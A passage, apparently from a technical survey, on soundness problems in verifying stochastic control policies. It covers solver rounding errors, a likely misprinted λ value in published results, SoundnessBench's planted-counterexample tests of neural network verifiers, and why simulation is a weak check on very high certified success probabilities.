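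Z3 avoids the problem for polynomial formulas by using exact arithmetic. Sum-of-squares solvers generally do not, and Cao and colleagues limited the size of their polynomial coefficients for numerical stability. Mazouz and colleagues point to newer, more stable solvers and to methods that certify a solver's answer afterwards.

Results published by Cao and colleagues show why such a check is useful. For two benchmarks, they report solving the discounted condition with λ = 0.0009 and thresholds p of at least 0.6, which is impossible. The expected next value of h is at most 1, so h cannot exceed λ outside the target, yet it must be at least p on the initial set. The λ value is probably a misprint for a number close to 1, but a solver that accepted an infeasible problem would produce the same table.

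Bugs in a verifier can be as serious as rounding errors. SoundnessBench tests ordinary neural network verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. A verifier that declares such a network safe is wrong, and the benchmark has exposed errors in established tools this way. Stochastic verifiers would benefit from a similar test, since several algorithms, as published, skip cells that the accompanying theorems require them to check. A simple version would add a narrow spike to a valid certificate, just outside the target, and see whether the verifier still accepts it.

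Simulation is a weaker safeguard. If a policy has a certified success probability of 0.9 but fails in half of its runs, there is an error in the model, the theorem or the code. But if the certified probability is 0.999999, it would take about three million runs without a failure to support the claim at 95 percent confidence. Without millions of runs, simulation could easily miss an error that makes the true failure rate several times higher than the certified one.
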